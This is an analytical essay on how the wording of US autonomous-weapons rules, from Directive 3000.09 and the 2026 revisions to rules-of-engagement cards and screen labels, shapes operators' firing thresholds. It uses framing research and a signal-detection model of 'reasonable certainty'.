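# How the wording of rules for autonomous weapons affects human operators' decisions

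## What counts as an effect of wording

Armed forces control the use of weapons largely through written texts: directives from a defence ministry, rules of engagement from a headquarters, and operating procedures and specifications for each system. As machines take over more of the finding and selecting of targets, these texts must also specify which decisions remain with a person. Governments, lawyers and manufacturers have argued for more than a decade about what the key terms mean. Researchers have given far less attention to the separate, psychological question of whether the wording changes what the operator decides.

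In a hypothetical case, an air-defence operator on a warship has a few seconds to decide whether to fire at an approaching contact that software has tagged hostile. Her rule allows her to fire if she has "reasonable certainty" that the contact is hostile. If she shoots down an airliner, that is a false engagement, an attack on something that is not a lawful target. If she lets a missile through, that is a missed engagement. Her threshold is how probable it must seem to her that the contact is hostile before she fires, and the phrase "reasonable certainty" is meant to set that threshold.

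Changing a rule's standard to "high confidence" can change what the rule requires, while restating the same rule as a prohibition changes only its phrasing. Either change might affect when an operator fires, so the two are easy to confuse.

### Operators, commanders and machines

The operator is the person who activates, supervises, approves or stops a weapon system. The commander sets the operator's limits, mainly through rules of engagement, which are a command's orders on when, where, against whom and how its people may use force.

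The usual reference for defining autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). The definition includes supervised systems, whose operators can override the weapon but do not have to act for it to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

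A decision-support system is software that sorts information or proposes targets and leaves the decision to use force to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. Newer ones learn from data, and some propose targets.

The operator on the warship could be using decision support, where the software tags the contact and then waits for her, or a supervised autonomous weapon, where the battery fires by itself while she watches. Air defence is one of the few uses for which the Pentagon waives its senior review of autonomous weapons. Its directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or saturating attacks, provided the targets are materiel.

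Sometimes only a procedure separates the two arrangements. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the defence company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone and have been marketed by the company with an "operator on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. The drones therefore reportedly run as semi-autonomous weapons, by design and by standing procedure, although they could run autonomously.

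### The same rule, an open rule, a new rule

The warship's order could read "Engage only if you are reasonably certain that the contact is hostile" or "Do not engage unless you are reasonably certain that the contact is hostile." Logically, both permit and forbid the same shots, so they are equivalent wordings, meaning texts that state the same rule or fact in different words. If otherwise similar operators fired more often under one than under the other, only the phrasing could explain the difference. That would be a framing effect in the strict sense, a change in choice caused by how something is stated while the facts and the options stay the same.

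Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 edition of the directive referred to a "human operator", while the 2023 edition dropped the word "human" and defined an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". Under that glossary definition, the new phrase covers the same people as the old one, but a reader who skips the glossary might still wonder why someone removed the word.

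Open wording, by contrast, leaves readers to decide what the key term means. The directive requires designers to build weapons so that the people who command and operate them keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, and Just Security reports that this standard has no formal or agreed definition. The vagueness is deliberate, and in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. It also depends on the time available, the weapon's function and the ways the weapon might fail.

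The same article has a better example of what openness could mean in the field. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. Two officers reading the same text could disagree in good faith about whether the single tanks are still the group that the operator selected.

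Framing effects are hard to isolate with open wordings such as "reasonable certainty". Two operators who act differently under that phrase may be following different rules, because one reads it as a 70 per cent probability and the other as 95. Replacing it with "high confidence" might change their behaviour, but an experimenter could not call the phrases equivalent without first measuring what probability readers attach to each.

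A rule change is a new text that permits or requires something different, so its author intends behaviour to change. The nearest current example is American targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine says that a human initiates actions in current practice, and envisages future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That passage is in a chapter on the future and does not yet authorize anything; a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If an order put the passage into force, the operator would move from approving, where the machine waits for consent, to monitoring, where it acts while a person watches. Between these two roles is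 the veto, where the machine acts unless the person stops it. If operators then stepped in less often, the change in their role would be enough to explain it.

Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) use a broader definition in *The Psychology of Framing*, a long review of the research. They count as framing any change in the structure or content of language that measurably affects what people think, feel or do. That definition suits a review of political and health messages, but it is too broad for military orders, because every order that anybody obeyed would count as a successful frame.

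People who draft rules have reason to care about equivalent wordings, open terms and changes to the rule itself. If one of two equivalent wordings produces fewer false engagements and no more missed ones, the drafter can adopt it without reopening the legal argument. An open term leaves part of the threshold to the reader, so the drafter should know where readers set it and how much they differ. When the rule itself changes, the concern is whether operators' behaviour changes as much as the drafter intended, or more. A single revision can combine all three, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one affected operators' decisions. Directive 3000.09 may soon provide an example, because the White House has ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days. No reissued text had been reported by September 2026.

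### Kinds of framing and what might explain them

Psychologists commonly sort framing effects into three kinds, after a typology that Irwin Levin, Sandra Schneider and Gary Gaeth published in 1998.

- In risky-choice framing, people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, and the experimenter states the outcomes as gains or as losses. In the classic experiment, about a disease outbreak, most people took the sure option when they read of lives saved and gambled when they read of deaths.
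- Attribute framing describes one feature of a thing positively or negatively. People rate ground beef as less greasy and better tasting under the label "75% lean" than under "25% fat", and the gap remains even when they taste it after reading the label.
- Goal framing stresses either the benefit of acting or the cost of not acting. In one study, female students read a booklet on the human papillomavirus vaccine in one version or the other. The version about costs raised their intention to get vaccinated, but only among those who reported several sexual partners and rarely used contraception.

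All of these have counterparts on the warship. A commander can describe holding fire as a risk to the crew or as a risk to an airliner's passengers. The manufacturer can report the software's hit rate or its error rate, and an order can emphasize what firing protects or what not firing leaves exposed.

One family of explanations for why wording matters even to someone who understands both versions is that it draws more attention to some considerations than to others. Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which students read a news report about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally at their university, under a headline about either free speech or safety. Those who read the free-speech version were more tolerant of the rally. Simple priming, where a word makes related ideas come to mind faster, did not seem to be the cause, since a reaction-time test found no trace of it. Instead, the version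 students read affected how much weight they gave to free speech and to public order.

Another explanation is that readers infer what the author meant. People who read that "girls do just as well as boys at math" tend to conclude that boys are naturally better at it, because the sentence treats boys as the standard. The bias disappears when the sentence is "girls and boys do equally well at math". Something similar may happen on emergency lines, which are closer to the warship because the staff follow a script under time pressure. In a study of nearly 200 calls in Perth, Australia, the script had call-takers say "tell me exactly what happened", but about 60 per cent of the time they said "tell me what's happened". When they did, callers talked for 9 seconds on average instead of 18, and the ambulance dispatch time was 50 seconds instead of 58. Perhaps "what happened" invites the whole story,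 while "what's happened" invites only the present emergency. However, the call-takers chose the wording themselves, so other differences between the calls could account for part of the gap.

Wording may also affect decisions through emotion. A meta-analysis of 30 years of communication research found that gain frames tend to produce positive feelings and loss frames negative ones, and that these feelings strengthen the frame's influence.

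The explanations can all be true, but they point to different remedies. If "do not engage unless" works by drawing attention to the airliner, a checklist that makes every operator consider both possibilities should shrink the effect. If it works by inference, the operator has taken the prohibition as a sign that her commander wants caution, and a plain statement of the commander's intent should remove the difference. It would also be odd to call that inference an error. Flusberg and colleagues argue that framing effects in general are a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. This is a problem for the strict definition, because readers can learn different things about a writer from two logically equivalent sentences. If the effect depends on emotion, calm laboratory tests may be a poor guide, since intense feeling seems to strengthen some framing effects and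 weaken others.

### What anyone has tested

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the wording of an actual autonomous-weapons rule and measures what operators then choose. Militaries may have run such experiments without publishing them.

The closest thing to a systematic check is a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a subject. In *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison (2025) looked for research on what affects operators' decisions to deploy these weapons. They screened 642 publications and found none that directly examined the decisions of field operators. Most were about governance, design and development. The review covers only the decision to deploy an autonomous weapon, so relevant work may exist on people who approve a software system's proposals. Still, if hardly anyone has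 studied how operators decide, it is not surprising that the wording of their rules has gone untested.

Writers on military AI sometimes assert these effects without direct evidence. Wood and colleagues state that framing effects mean decision-support systems may undermine judgment, citing only the original 1981 paper with the disease problem. The worry is reasonable, but answering a questionnaire about a hypothetical epidemic is very different from making a decision as a trained operator with a radar picture and an order.

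The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from several sources. General framing experiments are plentiful and are the best at holding the facts constant while the words change, but their subjects are mostly not soldiers, and some striking results have not held up. In a study of the 2008 US election, turnout was 95.5 per cent among people whose survey asked about being "a voter" and 81.8 per cent among those whose survey used the phrase "to vote", but later teams failed to reproduce the effect. A drafter should therefore give little weight to a single large wording effect.

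Research on unmanned vehicles is closer to the task of operating autonomous weapons. *Towards human-robot interaction* framed an earthquake rescue and a Mars rock-sampling mission positively or negatively and also varied the probabilities. This design can show whether framing affects people who direct machines remotely. Because it includes no weapons or rules, it cannot show the effect of wording that carries a commander's authority.

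Military simulations have more suitable participants. Christen, Narvaez and colleagues gave civilians and US Air Force cadets dilemmas involving remotely piloted aircraft, in missions that included military and firefighting ones. Comparing the two groups helps show how far results from ordinary volunteers apply to military personnel. But the researchers varied the mission, which changes the situation. The Australian Army's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* examines the effect of the machine itself, and its preliminary findings suggest that some of the alarm and some of the optimism about such tools may be unfounded. Because neither project varied the wording of a rule, their results can't show a drafter which phrase to use.

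Surveys sometimes vary the words about weapons directly. In the student thesis *Artificial Intelligence in the Military*, Biester (2025) described a military AI to young adults as either a decision-support tool or an autonomous decision-maker and measured their trust. Those descriptions give the machine different powers, so this is not strict framing either. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* presents an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks shifted support for the weapons in similar ways across countries, while the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. This is evidence about how new information affects what the public will accept, and it has little bearing on when an operator fires.

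Research on automation, including automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it), can show how readily people defer to a hostile tag, but the experimenters usually vary the machine or its display and keep the instructions the same. Legal psychologists have studied how jurors interpret phrases such as "reasonable doubt", the closest civilian counterpart to "reasonable certainty". Their work is the best source on how widely readers of an open standard can differ, but jurors judge past events and can discuss them, while the operator on the warship has seconds to decide and may be a target herself.

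Police forces and armies have also rewritten their rules on the use of force, and these cases involve real people, weapons and consequences. But commanders tend to introduce new training and closer supervision along with the new wording, often after a scandal, and any of these could explain a fall in shootings.

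## From directive to console: which words reach the operator

An operator on a warship has probably never read Directive 3000.09. The words she knows come from a card, a briefing, drills and a screen. Some of the people who wrote those words had read the directive, and others had read only a text based on it. If the directive's wording affects when she fires, it does so mostly through designers, trainers and commanders, who each had to decide what to keep and what to spell out.

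In simplified form, the chain for an American operator runs as follows.

| Text | Who writes it | Who works from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International instrument | Diplomats, by consensus | Governments |
| National directive | The Pentagon's policy office | Weapon designers, testers, trainers, the armed services |
| Targeting doctrine | The Joint Staff | Staffs that plan and approve strikes |
| Rules of engagement | A headquarters and its lawyers | Subordinate commanders |
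| Card, briefing and drills | Unit officers, lawyers and instructors | The operator |
| Label on the screen | The manufacturer and the programme office | The operator |

The last row is out of chronological order because designers often finalize the screen years before a headquarters writes the rules of engagement for a particular operation. The operator therefore has to combine two texts written by people who may never have seen each other's work.

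### The international text

International humanitarian law already applies to the operator, whatever weapon she uses. It obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate civilian harm and to take feasible precautions. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that governments have yet to agree on a separate protocol for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

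On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two more years. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group is to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had instead called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

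Much of the argument in Geneva was about a verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to "negotiate" and that the conference settled on "develop". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters the same morning that states had a mandate to "elaborate". "Develop" and "elaborate" may both be translations of the French *élaborer*. The verb mattered to diplomats because "negotiate" suggests that a treaty is coming. The dispute shows that delegates at this level choose words for what governments can accept, though this particular choice won't affect when any operator fires.

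The terms on human control have a similar history. Working drafts that the expert group discussed in 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines two rival terms. American officials prefer "judgment". Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the United States has consistently opposed the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control". He explains that this phrase implies closer supervision than many existing precision-guided weapons receive. A government that accepts the combined phrase can use whichever noun it prefers in its own rules, and "context-appropriate" lets it decide how much judgement or control each situation requires.

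### Directive 3000.09

The directive's best-known requirement, that weapons must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", is an instruction to designers. A much less famous sentence, a page later, covers operators. It requires people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, so the Department of Defense is in effect referring its operators to other documents.

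The directive also assigns responsibility for putting its main phrase into practice. The armed services develop tactics and training for each system, an under secretary oversees training policy, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff publishes joint doctrine. The services must then certify that operators have learned to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase can therefore reach a training certificate undefined, since the directive does not require anyone to define it.

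Some of the directive's definitions are easy to lose before they reach the operator. Designers have to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", which the glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives. Under this definition, minimizing "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Without the glossary, the phrase sounds like an order to make mistaken attacks as rare as possible, so an instructor who copies it onto a slide alone makes the policy more cautious than intended. An operator who learned from that slide might accept more missed engagements to avoid a false one.

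Horowitz's article is mainly about what the directive does not require. The directive never uses the words "human in the loop", an omission he describes as intentional. It requires a human to make an informed decision before anyone uses force, but that decision need not be about an individual target.

Horowitz's examples place the decision progressively further from the operator. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. A commander authorizes its use, and an operator switches it to automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can handle. Horowitz then imagines a missile that finds its own target by computer vision and that the operator can't overrule after launch. In a third case, uncrewed aircraft have orders to attack enemy bombers. The commander exercises human judgment by authorizing the mission, and nobody approves each bomber as a target. Horowitz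 expects an autonomous tank to need closer oversight than any of these, because it would meet more varied circumstances and targets.

Any of these arrangements could satisfy the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment," so an experiment on whether that wording makes operators more careful would first have to specify which of these jobs the operator has.

Readers have also misread the directive as saying things it does not. Horowitz writes that before the 2023 revision, advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought it had prohibited autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Horowitz at the revision's launch describing one aim as "clarifying the language" and the result as "not a major policy change". Two years later, he was still correcting the same misunderstandings.

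He thinks these mistakes do harm by discouraging the services from developing weapons that the policy permits. He is not a neutral source, since his office wrote the text and he wants the military to adopt more autonomy, and he names no programme that was delayed or dropped. If he is right, though, a mistaken belief that the policy prohibits these weapons has held back work inside the Pentagon for years.

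Some officials repeat the misreading. In June 2026, a Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claimed that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such statement, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further action from the operator. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review does use the loop phrase for nuclear weapons, which may add to the confusion.

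If the commander of an air-defence unit believes the official, he might write into his unit's procedures that the operator must consent to every shot, which the directive does not require. A designer who had read the directive could build the battery to fire without consent. Both would think they were following the same policy, but the battery would fire without waiting for the consent that the operator's card requires.

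### The revisions of 2026

President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. Pentagon rules had previously required one only once a decade. Annual reviews could keep the text closer to the technology, but trainers and unit staffs would have to keep up with the changes, and some operators would probably be working from last year's version.

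The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which never uses the phrase "human judgment". The memorandum calls for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A person could meet that definition by watching an engagement and stopping it or, arguably, by studying the results afterwards and adjusting the software before the next mission. If the new directive adopts the term "controllable", its drafters will have to specify which of these they mean or leave the choice to designers.

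A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and by forces acting on recommendations from decision-support systems. The current directive covers software that cues targets to an operator as part of a weapon system, but it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a stand-alone decision-support program that sends proposals to a headquarters probably falls outside it.

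The 90 days ran out on 3 September. On 16 September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, 2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the source of the department's requirements.

Congress may put some of the wording into law. The Senate's defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027 would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS points out that the bill does not detail what that judgment would involve.

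The Senate committee was more specific about autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, systems would have to allow supervision by human operators and include ways to intervene or terminate. They would also need a fail-safe that enables manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. This looks more like a rule change, though the association describes it as an elaboration of the old phrase. Horowitz's missile meets his reading of human judgment but might well fail the committee's requirements, because nobody can overrule it after launch. In June the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor, and committee wording often changes before a bill becomes law.

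AP reports that the AI company Anthropic asked for a contractual promise to keep its technology out of fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. The June memorandum also tells agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. An operator would never see such a clause, but it could determine whether her software can act without her.

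### Targeting doctrine

The joint targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, is a level below the directive and sets out how the armed forces choose what to strike. Bloomberg News quotes its description of current practice: "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". The doctrine thus uses the phrase that Horowitz's office had kept out of the directive. The description is also incomplete, since a Phalanx in automatic mode fires without a person initiating each shot.

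Readers can find support in this doctrine for quite different attitudes toward automation. The chapter on the future envisages AI that initiates actions under human monitoring, but also suggests that the speed of warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Other passages warn against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix cautions that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply any.

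An instructor with an hour to teach all this has to choose what to cover. Students who hear mostly about the appendix may understand their job differently from students who hear mostly about the future chapter, although both groups have studied the same doctrine. Outsiders would struggle to find out which lecture is more common, or even to check a lecture against the original, because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

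Doctrine can also depend on people who are no longer there to apply it. The April revision adds material on reducing civilian harm. Military Times reports that a month later the department's inspector general released a review of its civilian-harm programme. The programme had lost or reassigned staff, funding for its data platform had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. A headquarters can still copy the new material into an order, but it has fewer specialists to explain how operators should apply it at a console.

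### From policy to equipment

There is very little data on how much of a high-level text reaches the people who build the equipment. The closest is a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors asked ten officials working on ten weapons and tools with AI about six tenets of "responsible AI" from a 2021 Pentagon memo. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, which the tenets encourage.

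Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a reliable percentage, and some of them were at an early stage. The tenets were also never binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that they came in a memo and not in a department instruction, so a directive ought to fare better. But one of the obstacles would affect a directive too. The officials wanted more access to people who knew the guidelines, and the division that helps to teach them had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. A programme team that can't find anyone to explain a phrase will decide for itself what the phrase means.

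### Rules of engagement, cards and drills

Rules of engagement adapt general policy to a particular operation. A headquarters drafts them with its lawyers, usually in classified form, and lower units condense them into a card or a briefing. The operator may already have finished her training by then. The directive requires the services to train operators for rules that are "applicable or reasonably expected to be applicable", so an instructor sometimes has to guess what the operator's orders will be.

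In *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (1994), the US Army lawyer Mark Martins argued that armies expect too much from drafting and write rules of engagement like statutes, as though soldiers would interpret the text and courts would deal with those who got it wrong. A soldier who may be under attack has no time to interpret anything, so he falls back on what he has practised. Martins wanted soldiers to rehearse a few standing principles in realistic scenarios until the right response became a habit. He arranged these principles under the acronym RAMP: return fire, anticipate attack, measure the amount of force, and protect with deadly force only human life and any property the commander has designated.

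His cases from Beirut and Somalia show opposite failures. In October 1983 a suicide bomber drove a truck into the US Marines' building at Beirut airport and killed 241 American servicemen. The sentries' weapons were unloaded, as instructed, and the truck was past them before they could stop it. After an attack on the US embassy that April, the Marines guarding it had received a separate card with broader authority to fire. In Somalia a decade later, some troops were too quick to shoot. A court martial convicted one Marine of assault for firing at a boy who had snatched his sunglasses.

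The Somali case fits Martins's argument well, since troops there carried cards and this man fired anyway. The Beirut case fits less well. The sentries were following their instructions, and more practice in those instructions would not have led them to load their weapons. They needed a different rule, or at least the embassy's card. Both cases are single incidents used as illustrations, so they can't show how often good training makes up for a badly written rule.

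A more general reply to Martins is that training also depends on written text, because somebody has to write the scenarios, the instructor's script and the criteria for marking a trainee's decision right or wrong. Even his four principles depend on their wording. "Anticipate attack" means not waiting for the first shot, while "confirm the threat" might have taught soldiers a slower habit under the same law. A shorter standard, such as three questions that end in shoot or don't shoot, would be easier to drill. But more would depend on each word, and soldiers would have rehearsed any ambiguity hundreds of times before it caused an incident. If Martins is right about habit, the wording of an instructor's script matters much more than lawyers suppose, and the wording of a directive matters less.

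Air-defence crews, like soldiers with rifles, learn by repetition, but part of the rule is built into their equipment. The software determines when the battery waits for consent and what the crew sees during the wait.

### The screen

When the operator decides, she is looking at a symbol, a label such as "hostile" and perhaps a button, and is unlikely to be reading her card. In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Military Times reports her concern that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. For such a person, the label may be the only part of the chain from directive to console that influences the decision.

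A label can also introduce a threshold that nobody at headquarters chose. Suppose the manufacturer set the "hostile" tag to appear when the software puts the probability at 80 per cent. Years later, a headquarters requires "reasonable certainty", by which its lawyers mean about 95 per cent. An operator who treats the tag as settling the matter will fire at contacts that headquarters meant her to leave alone. This error can occur even though the manufacturer and the lawyers each did their job, because the tag and the directive use different thresholds.

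The Pentagon has a review that could catch this for some weapons. Before the services field an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, three senior officials must verify that its interface, doctrine and training allow operators to exercise appropriate judgment and follow the expected rules of engagement. The warship's battery is exempt from that approval because it defends a crewed ship against sudden attack, so its crew relies on the Navy's own certification. If the rules change at sea, the crew also relies on someone aboard knowing what the battery's programmers meant by the "hostile" tag.

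## How sure is sure enough: words that set the threshold for firing

Two operators who read "reasonable certainty" as different probabilities will sometimes treat the same radar picture differently, and both will believe they followed the order. How much this matters depends on how many contacts fall between those two probabilities. A simple model from signal detection theory gives a rough idea. Psychologists use the theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they act.

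### From a phrase to a cut-off

Suppose a single number, x, summarizes everything the operator knows about a contact, such as its speed, height and course, and is higher when the contact looks more hostile. Among non-hostile contacts, x follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among hostile contacts, x has the same spread but a mean of d, so a larger d makes the two kinds easier to tell apart. A share q of all contacts is hostile. The operator fires when the probability that a contact is hostile reaches her threshold, p.

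By Bayes' rule, the odds that a contact with evidence x is hostile are:

[q/(1 − q)] × e^(dx − d²/2)

The first factor is the odds before she has seen any evidence. The second is how many times more often hostile contacts produce that value of x than non-hostile ones do. She fires when the odds reach p/(1 − p), and solving for x gives her cut-off:

x* = d/2 + [ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln((1 − q)/q)]/d

The term d/2 is the midpoint between the two means. When half the contacts are hostile, any threshold above 50 per cent puts the cut-off above this midpoint. The cut-off rises further if hostile contacts are rarer.

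Let d be 2 and q be 0.5. An operator who fired at everything above the halfway point would judge about 84 per cent of each kind correctly. These values are illustrative and do not describe any real sensor.

| Reading of "reasonable certainty" | Cut-off x* | Non-hostile contacts engaged | Hostile contacts engaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1.42 | 7.7% | 72% |
| 80% | 1.69 | 4.5% | 62% |
| 90% | 2.10 | 1.8% | 46% |
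| 95% | 2.47 | 0.7% | 32% |

The operator who reads the phrase as 90 per cent certainty makes less than a quarter as many false engagements as the one who reads it as 70 per cent, but she lets through 54 per cent of the hostile contacts instead of 28 per cent. Both are acceptable readings of the English, and which is better depends on whether the ship is in more danger of being hit or of shooting down an airliner.

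A numerical threshold can express that comparison. If a false engagement is F times as bad as a missed one, firing does less expected harm than holding fire once the probability that the contact is hostile exceeds F/(F + 1). A 90 per cent threshold implies that a false engagement is nine times as bad, 95 per cent implies 19 times, and 70 per cent implies a little over twice. The old legal maxim that it is better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person corresponds to a threshold of about 91 per cent. A commander who writes "reasonable certainty" leaves the operator to choose this ratio, although weighing the crew against the airliner's passengers is arguably the commander's job.

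Disagreement between crews about the threshold also makes a fleet less effective. If half the crews use a threshold of 70 per cent and the other half use 90, together they engage 4.8 per cent of non-hostile contacts and 59 per cent of hostile ones. If all the crews used the same threshold, they could engage 63 per cent of hostile contacts with the same rate of false engagements. A headquarters therefore benefits when crews read the rule the same way, even if it has no strong view on which reading is best.

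The phrase matters much less when the evidence is good. With d at 4 instead of 2, an operator who reads the phrase as 70 per cent certainty engages 96 per cent of hostile contacts, and one who reads it as 90 per cent engages 93 per cent. Both engage fewer than 2 per cent of non-hostile contacts. Wording should therefore make the most difference with ambiguous contacts, which are also the ones that lead to inquiries.

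A threshold phrase also gives the operator no information about q. Suppose she trained in drills where half the contacts were hostile, and then goes on a patrol where one in twenty is. If she keeps her old cut-off of 2.10, about 42 per cent of the contacts she fires at will not be hostile, although she believes each was at least 90 per cent likely to be hostile. If she adjusts correctly, her cut-off rises to 3.57 and she engages only 6 per cent of the hostile contacts. Her commander may find that intolerable, but a 90 per cent rule requires it when the evidence is this poor and hostile contacts are this rare.

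Real operators do not do this arithmetic, and fear or fatigue could change their decisions more than any phrase. The model shows only how much an operator's reading of a phrase could matter if everything else stayed the same.

### What a "hostile" tag adds

Suppose software tags 90 per cent of hostile contacts as hostile and wrongly tags 10 per cent of the others, with errors unrelated to the operator's own evidence. If half the contacts are again hostile, a tagged contact is 90 per cent likely to be hostile before she considers that evidence. The tag alone therefore meets the 90 per cent reader's threshold. Her cut-off falls from 2.10 to 1.0, and she fires at about 16 per cent of the wrongly tagged non-hostile contacts. The 70 per cent reader's cut-off falls to 0.32, and she fires at 37 per cent of them.

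With the tag, the stricter operator's total rate of false engagements falls slightly, to about 1.6 per cent, because she becomes very reluctant to fire at anything without a tag. The share of hostile contacts she engages rises from 46 to 77 per cent. Her errors are now concentrated among the contacts that the software got wrong.

The operator gives the tag the weight it deserves, so this is not automation bias. But an investigator who reconstructed one of her mistakes would find that she had fired on radar evidence she would have rejected without the tag. He might accuse her of deferring to the machine, and she could reply that her orders required reasonable certainty and that the tag gave her good reason to be certain.

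The order could settle this by specifying whether the tag counts as evidence. A rule requiring 90 per cent certainty "on evidence other than the system's classification" would keep her cut-off at 2.10, but would lose nearly all the benefit of the software.

The calculation depends on her knowing the software's error rates, and on its errors being independent of hers. That independence is doubtful if her judgment and the software's output are based on the same radar return. An unusual flight path could then cause errors in both, and she would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

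### How far apart readers are

There seem to be no published figures on how air-defence operators interpret "reasonable certainty". The nearest evidence comes from intelligence analysts, whose work involves writing and reading phrases such as "very likely".

In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) studied 34 Canadian analysts who were taking a training course and 27 British analysts. The analysts rated how well each probability from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten, could replace a phrase. The researchers took the best-fitting probability as that analyst's reading of the phrase.

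In a newer experiment that is closer to targeting, *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) gave 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets a chart that linked 12 people to an insurgent group. Each link carried an English phrase such as "highly likely", and participants estimated the probability that the person belonged to the group.

| Phrase | US official range | UK range in Ho and colleagues | Canadian analysts, mean (standard deviation) | UK analysts, mean (standard deviation) | Dutch participants, median |
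| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain(ly) | 95–99% | over 90% | 84 (24) | 89 (15) | 95 |
| Very or highly likely | 80–95% | 75–85% | 83 (17) | 83 (11) | 85 |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% | 69 (25) | 74 (20) | 70 |
| Remote chance | 1–5% | under 10% | 23 (31) | 17 (32) | 30 |

The averages for "very likely" vary little, even when compared with civilian medicine, where *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that pooled such estimates, found an average of 84 per cent. But individuals differ widely, and "almost certainly" is a particular problem for anyone who wants a strict rule. The Canadian analysts on average barely distinguished it from "very likely", and their mean for it was below the bottom of the American range. In the model, an operator with an 84 per cent threshold would engage about 3.5 per cent of non-hostile contacts,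 five times as many as one with a 95 per cent threshold.

The gap between the Dutch participants' highest and lowest readings was even wider, averaging 64 percentage points across all eight phrases. Readings of "remote chance" ran from 5 to 65 per cent. These ranges depend only on the two most extreme readers of each phrase, so they exaggerate typical disagreement. The participants also read English as a second language, and the gaps might be smaller among native speakers. But some of the people who read a coalition headquarters' orders will be reading in a second language too.

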